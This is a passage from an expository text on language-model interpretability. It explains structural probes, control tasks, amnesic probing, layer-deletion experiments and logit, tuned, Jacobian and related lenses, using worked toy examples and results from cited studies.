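Training looks for a single B that makes these predictions as accurate as possible across all the training sentences. Squared distances can match a tree exactly if every link is a step of length one at right angles to all the other steps:

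| Word | Bh | Squared distance from "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| bark | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dogs | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| behind | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| fence | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of these links matched trees drawn by people:

| Method | Correct links |
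|---|---|
| Link each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 59.8% |
| Probe on ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| Probe on BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% |

The random network mixes information between words but has learned nothing about grammar, so comparing it with BERT-large suggests that about 23 points of BERT's score come from what the model learned. A second matrix was trained so that the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth in the tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the main word of the sentence 90.1% of the time. Giving Bh more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, so the tree takes up a fairly small part of the full vectors, which have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

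In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt gives a few examples with plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together as he added more nouns, although the trees contained other mistakes. This doesn't show how a model predicts a verb, because the verb was already in BERT's input, whereas a model continuing "The dogs behind the fence" has no vector for the verb yet. Hewitt also points out that a probe can only show that a model encodes a property in a form the probe can extract.

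### What changes with depth in newer models

A word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) stays readable through more layers than its lexeme (the base form, such as "dog" for "dogs"). Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for both, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, linear probes identified the inflection with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy at all layers. Accuracy for the lexeme started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, though less in the larger models that predict the next word than in BERT. The largest fall was in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Part of the difference between inflection and lexeme may come from the task, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors involved rare words.

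The fall may not be steady. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the current token's embedding from each layer of models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before dropping again near the end.

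When a model reads from left to right, earlier positions have no access to the current token, so they can't supply its identity later. Apart from what the model could guess from context, the information about the token that probes recover in late layers must therefore also have been in the middle layers' vectors at the same position. So if a linear probe fails in the middle layers, that doesn't mean the model has discarded the token.

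Meaning did not immediately become easier to read from the vectors when the wording became harder to read. Rizwan and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors or by the last token's vector. Performance on tasks such as classification and retrieval improved in the early layers, fell at about 40 to 60% of the model's depth, and recovered near the top. Another test checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. Failures were most common in the middle layers and remained frequent in later ones when the sentences differed only in an attribute or a relation. These tests concern whole sentences, so the dip doesn't imply that the model stops representing "dog" as an animal halfway through.

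Syntax is often easiest to read in those same middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was most readable, and middle layers were the most common answer. But the studies usually found syntax in other layers too, and they divided "middle" from "upper" layers at different points. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntax appears in earlier layers than meaning, and partially confirms it.

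So the order found in BERT holds only loosely. Grammar tends to become readable before more complex meaning, but later properties don't simply replace earlier ones. Inflection stays readable throughout, and the token's identity can become readable again after fading. Facts about a named person or company also build up over many layers, as Geva and colleagues found at the last token of names in GPT-2.

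### Deleting and swapping layers

Language models can lose a layer, or have two neighbouring layers swapped, and still keep most of their accuracy, which suggests that each layer does not perform one necessary step of a fixed sequence. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They either left one layer's additions out of the residual stream or ran two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, but changes to the first layer were catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

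Residual connections help to explain why swaps do so little damage. If two layers add f and g to a stream x, the two orders give

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) and x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

If neither layer uses the other's output, both orders give x + f(x) + g(x). Swapping middle layers did little harm, which suggests that neighbouring layers there often don't depend on each other's output. Deleting a layer removes f or g altogether, and in the middle of the models this did more harm than swapping.

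Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, partly from Microsoft's Phi models, to propose four "stages of inference":

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Combine tokens into words and names | Attention favours the previous five tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Up to the middle | Build features from context | Other studies' probes improve, while the model makes little progress towards its final prediction |
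| Prediction ensembling | From the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and adjust confidence | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

On this account, a model would copy "plural" from "dogs" to "fence" during feature engineering, and later neurons would use it to raise the score of "are". Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that the averages may not describe how a model processes any particular kind of token.

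The term "ensembling" suggests that many neurons each contribute a prediction of the next token, and that the model combines these predictions. To support this, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence for ensembling, because a probe with more inputs will usually do better even if the model combines those neurons in some other way.

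Other experiments support parts of the account. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an earlier deletion test in which only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely affected the predictions. Busigin and Pinter found that twelve models mostly assemble split words in the first 6 to 30% of their layers. This fits the first stage, though its boundary depends on how the model encodes position. They also found a direction in the early layers that predicts whether the model will have successfully assembled a word by the final layer. Given a random success and a random failure from natural text, the direction ranks them correctly 97% of the time.

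How well a model tolerates swapped layers also depends on its design. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that swapping layers in blocks of two harmed a fully looped model, which runs the same layers repeatedly, much more than an ordinary one. It also reports that running a block of four middle layers twice, without further training, improved performance on some simple reasoning tasks. Those layers can evidently use a stream they have already updated, which fits gradual refinement better than a strict sequence of single steps.

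Deletion experiments can't show which property a layer supplied. If the model still predicts "are" without layer 12, that layer might have added no information about grammatical number, or another layer might have added the same information.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe for grammatical number might learn from its training examples that "dogs" and "cars" are plural and "fence" is singular. It would then need the model's vector only to identify the word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a probe learns to label "walk" as a verb without using any information the model has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

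Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The researcher gives every word a random label, so "walk" might always count as a noun and "dogs" always as a verb. The researcher then relabels all the data in this way and trains the same kind of probe again. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, success on this control task has to come from memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

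selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 96% on the real task and 60% on the control, while a larger probe scores 97% and 90%. The linear probe's selectivity is 36 points and the larger probe's is 7, so the larger probe's extra point of accuracy could easily come from memorisation. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same tendency for inflection and lexemes in newer models.

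Li and Subramani found selectivity of 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. They conclude that the probes' early success with lexemes came mostly from surface correlations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats low selectivity as a sign that a probe may have used something spurious instead of the intended property.

However, near-zero selectivity is hard to interpret for lexemes. The form "dogs" determines both its lexeme, "dog", and its random label, so if a vector identifies the form perfectly, a probe can learn both tasks equally well and will have zero selectivity. The vector may still contain a lot of information about the word. Training a probe on some forms of a word and testing it on the others could show whether the model groups "dog" with "dogs".

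*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the related objection that vectors identifying words help a probe predict random labels, whereas control tasks assume that nothing in the model's vectors does. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

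### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a perfectly selective probe might detect a property that later layers don't use. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* and found that how well probes could extract syntax from a model did not predict how well that model did on tests of English grammar.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, examined a case where models encode a property but don't use it. The person who should leave is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. The researchers wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, and compared the models' answers with those of linear probes that had to choose between the same two people.

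For Qwen3-14B Instruct, when the task was to choose the right paraphrase, the results were:

| Sentence type | Model's answers correct | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| "told" (nearest noun is right) | 95.8% | 100% |
| "promised" (nearest noun is wrong) | 58.3% | 100% |

The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B Instruct did worse than guessing on questions about sentences like the one with "promised". It got 25% right, while the best probe got 90%. We would expect this if the model's output mostly follows the nearest noun even when its vectors contain enough information to find the right one.

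The best probe's score is somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues tried every layer with five combinations of word positions and reported the highest score. A model with 16 layers gives about 80 probes. If their answers were all random and independent, the best probe would typically get about 32 of the 48 sentences right, or 67%. Real probes on neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the best score expected by chance would be lower. Still, the best scores of 60% for Gemma-4 E4B and 63% for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct are not good evidence that these models represent the answer, though chance can't explain a score of 48 out of 48.

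A probe could also get a perfect score by detecting the main verb and learning during its own training that "promised" points to the earlier noun. The model would then contain the information needed for the answer without having computed the answer. Lu and colleagues treat the best score as an upper limit on what a linear probe can recover, and they also test the probe on verbs left out of its training.

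### Removing a property by projection

A more direct test of whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see what changes. If v is a direction of length one along which a probe reads the property, one can subtract the part of the vector x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

This operation, a projection, makes x′ · v = 0, so the probe can no longer read anything from the direction v. Everything at right angles to it stays the same.

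In the made-up model from the first section, the stream at "fence" was (2, 1, 1), with entries for a plural subject, an expected verb and barriers. Suppose one researcher's probe for plural subjects finds the correct direction, (1, 0, 0), while another's finds a tilted one, (0.8, 0.6, 0), perhaps because most plural subjects in its training data came just before a verb.

For the tilted direction, x · v = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the calculation is

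x′ = (2, 1, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.24, −0.32, 1)

| Direction removed | Stream afterwards | "are" | "is" | "gate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.24, −0.32, 1) | 0.08 | −0.40 | 1.32 |

Removing the correct direction leaves "are" and "is" equally likely, as it should, and both remain more likely than "gate". Removing the tilted direction also damages the information that a verb comes next, so "gate" becomes more likely than either verb. Someone who measured only whether the model still predicted "are" would attribute all of this damage to the loss of the plural. A better test measures the gap between the two verb forms and compares the damage with that from removing random directions.

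Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of test as amnesic probing. Because a second probe might find the same property along another direction, they trained a new linear probe after each removal, projected out its direction too, and continued until linear probes could no longer detect the property. In BERT, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected the model's word predictions.

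A model might use a property even if removing it does no damage. Projection removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers might use the same information in a non-linear form. Later layers might also restore what was removed. For example, if a researcher removes "the subject is plural" at "fence" in layer 10, an attention head in layer 12 can copy it from "dogs" again.

### Flipping grammatical number

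Removing a property only takes away a reason to prefer one verb, whereas reversing it should make the model choose the other. To reverse a property, one subtracts its part of the vector twice:

x′ = x − 2(x · v)v

With v = (1, 0, 0), the made-up stream changes from (2, 1, 1) to (−2, 1, 1). The logits of "are" and "is" swap, so "is" now has 2.5 and "are" has −1.5, while "gate" stays at 0. General damage to the vector would probably not swap two logits and leave the third unchanged.

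It matters how researchers check the result. Li and Subramani added the average difference between two inflections, such as "-ed" and "-ing", to the vectors of words in each layer. They counted the change as successful if their own linear probe then reported the new inflection. If the probe's weights are w, adding a vector v with strength λ changes its score by

w · (x + λv) − w · x = λ(w · v)

The score therefore changes whenever v and w overlap, even if no part of the model uses that direction. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the probe's output and not the model's. Their results show that inflection lies along a few consistent directions. Testing whether the model uses them would require changing the stored number of "dogs" from plural to singular and checking whether the model then writes "is".

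Some experiments on agreement do check the model's output. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed grammatical number from BERT's vectors and tested whether the model could still choose the right verb form. According to Li and Subramani's summary, BERT relies on a linear code for number in this task and stores grammatical number for nouns and verbs in separate subspaces, so removing the nouns' number directions could leave the number stored for a verb unchanged.

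Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, that also controlled the choice of verb. There is therefore good evidence that models both store and use number, which is true of few grammatical properties.

### Which properties have been shown to matter

The evidence of use is much stronger for some properties than for others:

| Property | Where probes or lenses read it best | Evidence that a model uses it |
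|---|---|---|
| Identity of a word or name | Early layers for single tokens, somewhat later for split words | Good: deleting the outputs that pointed to a split country name made Llama 2 7B miss its capital far more often |
| Grammatical number | Nearly all layers | Good: changing it, or the neurons that carry it, affects the choice of verb |
| Facts about a named thing | Middle and later layers, at the name's last token | Good: blocking attention to the name made the right answer much less likely in the GPT-type models tested |
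| Distances in a parse tree | Middle layers of BERT | None from the structural probe, which only reads the vectors |
| Who should leave after "promised" | Varies between models | Weak: the largest model tested often answered wrongly when a probe was right |

The BERT experiments support the same conclusion about semantic roles and coreference as about parse trees. Tenney and colleagues showed that probes can read both properties, but they state that this doesn't show how the model uses them.

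Correct verb agreement doesn't show that a model uses a whole parse tree. The model has to find the subject, but it could do so without representing the distances between all pairs of words. In the previous section's made-up model, one attention head attended to the word with a "main noun of the subject" feature and copied that noun's number, which was enough to choose "are". To show that a model uses the whole tree, researchers would have to change the tree distances while leaving such simpler features alone, and find that the model's choice of verb changes too.

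## How the vector comes to hold the next token

At the last position of "The dogs behind the fence", the vector starts as the embedding of "fence". After the last layer, it has to produce the highest score for the predicted next word, such as "are". A probe can follow one chosen property, such as grammatical number, through the layers in between. Researchers follow the rest of the change with a lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into a ranked list of tokens.

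### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a middle vector h as if it were the final one and applies the model's last normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

In the made-up model from the first section, leaving out normalisation, the lens finds these logits at "fence":

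| Point in the model | Stream | "are" | "is" | "gate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the attention head | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| After the neuron | (2, 1, 1) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The top token changes from "gate", which is related to the word just read, to "are". The differences between the rows give each component's contribution. The head raised "are" by 2 and lowered "is" by 2, while the neuron raised both verbs by 0.5 and lowered "gate" by 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this calculation direct logit attribution. It identifies which component wrote the answer, while the lens shows only the layer at which the answer becomes visible.

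The logit lens works if the middle layers store information along the directions that the unembedding reads. If an early layer stores "plural" along some other direction, and a later layer translates it into a preference for "are", the logit lens will show unrelated tokens until that later layer has run. The tuned lens tries to correct for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

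Training chooses A and b so that the result matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found this method more predictive and reliable than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. It also uses one matrix per layer, but calculates it from the effects of small changes:

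J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(middle vector at position t), for t′ ≥ t

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is how much the final vector's i-th number changes per unit change in the middle vector's j-th number. J averages these rates over effects on the same position and all later ones, across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The top tokens in the readout are therefore the ones that the middle vector tends to make the model output, at the same position or later, in an average context. If J left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

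### Why the lenses disagree

The tuned lens and the J-lens can disagree even when both have plenty of data. Suppose a made-up model has to name a planet's colour. A middle layer holds "Mars" with a strength m that is always 0 or 2. Later layers keep this value in the stream and add 3 to the score of "red" if m is above 1. When m is 2, the lenses give these scores:

| Lens | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
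| Logit lens | 2 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 2 | 3 |
| J-lens | 2 | 0 |

The tuned lens learns that the score of "red" is 1.5m, which fits both cases exactly, so it outputs "red" before the model has computed it. The J-lens measures the effect of tiny changes, and raising m from 2 to 2.01 doesn't affect "red" because m was already above the threshold. The logit lens gives the same result as the J-lens here only because the example stores "Mars" along the same direction at every layer.

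*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes this contrast as the difference between a local approximation and a line fitted to the whole distribution. If activations followed a bell curve in every direction, the average rate of change would equal the slope of the best-fitting line. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that real activations have outliers, so they don't follow a bell curve.

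Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question of this kind. To answer "red", the model first had to identify the planet as Mars.

| Lens | Top token as depth increases |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until about 58% of the way through the layers, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onwards |
| J-lens | "color" in the first readable layers, then "Mars", then "red" |

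In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix leaves the vector almost unchanged. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from b, which is the same for every text and reflects which tokens are common.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more broadly on six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these words highest in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens was best at every depth at predicting the model's actual next token, while the J-lens was mostly worse than even the logit lens. Predicting the output is different from describing what a middle layer contains, so neither ranking settles which lens is better in general.

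### From the word read to the word to come

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92% of the way through the layers, they show concepts the model is working with, many of which it never writes. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the middle layers gave "orange", along with words such as "fruit" and "imagine". The last layers gave "edly", the rest of the word. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout first, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

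The top token also tends to stay the same across neighbouring positions in the middle layers, but not in the early or late layers. This makes sense if the middle layers hold topics that stay relevant for a while, whereas the embedding in the early layers and the prediction in the late layers change with every token.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found that a word can have separate directions for these two roles. They studied Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers, using prompts that gave five examples of countries and their capitals and then a new country, such as France. To make the model answer "Tokyo", one can push the vector at the last position towards "Tokyo", or swap "France" for "Japan" at the country's own token and let later layers find the capital. They tried both edits with the word's unembedding vector, which the logit lens uses, and with its J-lens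 direction:

| Edit | Unembedding vector | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the last position towards another capital | Succeeds for at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 | Reaches 90% only at layer 28 |
| Swap the country at its own token, layer 20 | 2% | 73% |

The cosine similarity between a word's unembedding vector and its J-lens direction averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. An unembedding vector added at layer 7 can remain almost unchanged through the later layers and make the model output the word. The J-lens direction instead carries something that later layers can use and eventually turn into a word.

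So a model can move from input to output by adding "say Tokyo" beside "the country is Japan" at any depth, without rotating everything in the stream step by step. This is similar to Olah's suggestion that a copying head reads X and writes "say X". The stages proposed by Lad and colleagues suggest that models mostly do this in the second half of their layers. The push experiment doesn't show that Gemma itself writes "say Tokyo" at layer 7, because the researchers added a vector as long as the entire one already in the stream.

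The country's own vector stops affecting the answer at a fairly definite layer. Replacing the vector at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, the replacement had no effect, because later positions had already received the information needed for the answer.

### A small part of the vector with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the J-lens shows by swapping one concept for another. Each token has a lens vector, the direction that most raises its score in the readout. If the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the stream is (3, 0.5, 2), the swap exchanges the first two values and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0.5, 3, 2). Real lens vectors are not perpendicular, so the method first solves for how much of each vector the stream contains.

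For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might already partly represent "6", in which case the model wouldn't need to look up the number of legs. Swapping the answers directly tests this. If swapping the unspoken concept worked only by changing a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is good evidence that later layers process the concept further.

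The lens vectors account for little of the stream's variance, which measures how much activations vary between inputs. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining lens vectors without limit could reproduce any activation exactly. The researchers therefore limited how many vectors each combination could use and allowed no negative weights. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors improved the reconstruction more than random directions did. These vectors never explained more than an additional 10% of the total variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain.

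They then made vectors for whole concepts. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part made of 16 lens vectors, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. In a second experiment, they used vectors for the unspoken steps in 90 questions, and the part made of up to 25 lens vectors accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

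| Experiment | What counts as success | Lens part swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from a category, such as a sport | The new item reaches the model's five likeliest outputs | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unspoken step | The model's top answer changes to match | 61% | 28% |

In the first experiment, the researchers gave both changes the same length, so the difference in their effects doesn't come from one change being larger. Reaching the top five is a weaker result than changing the answer, and the second row is the better measure of what the model reasons with. The remainder had a substantial effect there, but most of that effect seems to pass through the lens vectors. When the researchers held the concept's lens values at their original levels in every layer, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

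A part with little variance can have a large effect because variance doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose a stream has one coordinate with a variance of 99 that no later layer reads, and another with a variance of 1 that later layers multiply by 10. The Jacobian picks out the second, which accounts for 1% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions chosen by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variance.

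These swaps changed the vectors at every position, so they couldn't establish where the model uses a concept. Zahedi and colleagues changed one position at a time in questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last position. Swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy at the last position. So a word that appears in a readout may not contribute to the answer at that position, even if it is a correct step towards it.

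### What the readout leaves out

The model can also use a property whose name never appears in the lens's readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the lens's top ten tokens at any position in the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Both questions came before the passage, so they could affect how the model processed it.

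The same pattern appeared with tense, dialect, register, tone and the grammatical number of a coming clause. For example, the lens might not show "plural" at any point in "The dogs behind the fence", although the model needs that property to choose "are". These examples show that the vector can hold a property even when the lens shows no word for it.

The lens finds directions that make the model output the word "adjective", not directions that make it output an adjective. Ostrow and colleagues give a related reason why grammar is hard to detect with the lens. They show that how strongly J carries a direction is the product of three quantities, which are the average size of the direction's effect, its steadiness across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. The subject of a document can have a steady effect for hundreds of tokens, while a word's part of speech has an effect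 only briefly.

Suppose a direction raises a score by 1 at the next position, lowers it by 1 at the one after, and continues to alternate. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens misses it. Multiplying the effects by +1 and −1 in turn before averaging would recover the direction. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses built this way and suggest using them for syntax, though they tested the lenses' selectivity only on toy models.

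Counting shows more clearly that the model can bypass the directions the lens reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, but the lens showed no character counts. Swapping the directions that represent numbers in the forties with those that represent numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Across eleven passages, the swaps reliably changed answers about the count but not where the model broke the line.

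In another experiment, the name of a passage's language was equally readable whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a label in the readout can affect one task without affecting another that uses the same text.

### Open models and small models

Other researchers have found the J-lens useful in open models, though how useful depends on the model and the word. In Gemma-3-4B, swapping countries worked 73% of the time, compared with 45% for swapping products in questions about the companies that make them. Swaps almost never worked for opposites or English-to-French translation. Replacing the whole vector worked in 80–88% of those cases, so the vector did contain the necessary information.

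The lens often couldn't find the word in those failed cases. Gemma's J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards, but at layer 4 it ranked the words in the opposites and translation tasks around 200th. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. Zahedi and colleagues think averaging is responsible, since the effect of "flat" on later words varies across its 24 senses, while "France" has much the same effect everywhere. This fits Ostrow and colleagues' finding that the lens favours directions with consistent effects.

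*The Jacobian lens* reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens in a 0.8-billion-parameter model, but both did poorly on the two hardest kinds of prompt. On a scale where 1 means always ranking the hidden word first, the J-lens scored 0.039 for rhymes and 0.053 for concepts that a passage evokes without naming. The logit lens scored 0.031 and 0.003.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a more negative result. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. Calculating J from 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. But the Anthropic team also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token, so this part of the result doesn't contradict their findings.

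In the GPT-2 test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, which is more surprising because the method includes later positions. But the lens averages over every later position to show what a vector could make the model say in many contexts, which is different from predicting the next five tokens in one particular text. A better replication would check whether the lens finds known intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, although models this small may solve few questions that require such a step.

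### Are the early layers really empty?

The noise in the first third of the layers could mean that these layers hold no concepts the model could put into words, or that the J-lens can't read these layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives good evidence for the second explanation. Calculating J involves working backwards from the output through every layer, and errors may build up on the way. The R-lens changes this backward calculation without changing how the model runs. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, simplifies the neurons' non-linear response, and divides credit equally between the two factors of a gated neuron.

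In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never found it there. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

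"Japan" could appear so close to "sushi" in the layers largely because the two words are associated. The post therefore also reports how much accuracy fell on 30 questions when each lens's direction for the unspoken step was removed. Removing the R-lens directions usually lowered accuracy more than removing those of the J-lens or logit lens. When directions were removed only from the first half of the layers, the same pattern held except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. At least some early-layer concepts therefore seem to matter for the answer, and the boundary at a third of the depth depends partly on which lens is used.

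In October 2026, Anthropic released a further version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the training text give very noisy rates of change, which distort a plain average. The J++ lens therefore groups each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version with eight clusters per layer. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens changes and filters out tokens that appear spuriously, which makes the lists easier to read but can't make the underlying directions more accurate. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

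Another limitation is that each lens vector stands for a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photoperiodism", which the tokeniser may split, leaving the lens with no vector for the whole word. The template lens, from the appendix to the J-lens paper, builds a vector for a word from passages that lead up to it, by averaging the activations just before the word would appear and adjusting the result for how activations normally vary. It can name "blackmail" where the J-lens shows only "black". Swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

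### Tokens further ahead

Pal and others (2023), cited by Ostrow and colleagues, found that a single vector can also contain information about tokens several positions ahead. Training encourages this because the model predicts better at a later position when it can copy information already computed at an earlier one.

Rhyme is a useful test of whether a model plans ahead, since the end of a line limits which words can lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses possible rhymes before it starts the line. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in a newer Claude model with the first line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light".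 The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending seems to influence the words leading up to it.

That one example has a simpler explanation. "Morning" often occurs near "light", so adding "light" to the vector might make "morning" more likely without any plan for how the line should end. Repeating the swap with rhymes that require an unrelated earlier word would help distinguish the two explanations.

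Zahedi and colleagues looked much further ahead, at questions that Gemma-3-4B answered after writing out its reasoning. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in the stream for 89–92% of questions that only required recalling a fact, and for 39–63% of questions with several steps. Plausible wrong answers reached the top in at most 5% of cases, so the readout wasn't just returning any word related to the question. The exception was ordering puzzles, where the answer appeared only once the model had written its final steps.

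These results concern particular words, but a model may also need to represent which situation it is in. Suppose a made-up source repeats a cycle of three steps: it writes 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can calculate how likely each step is to come next:

| Digits seen | Next step is "write 0" | Next step is "write 1" | Next step is "random" | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
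|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 75% |

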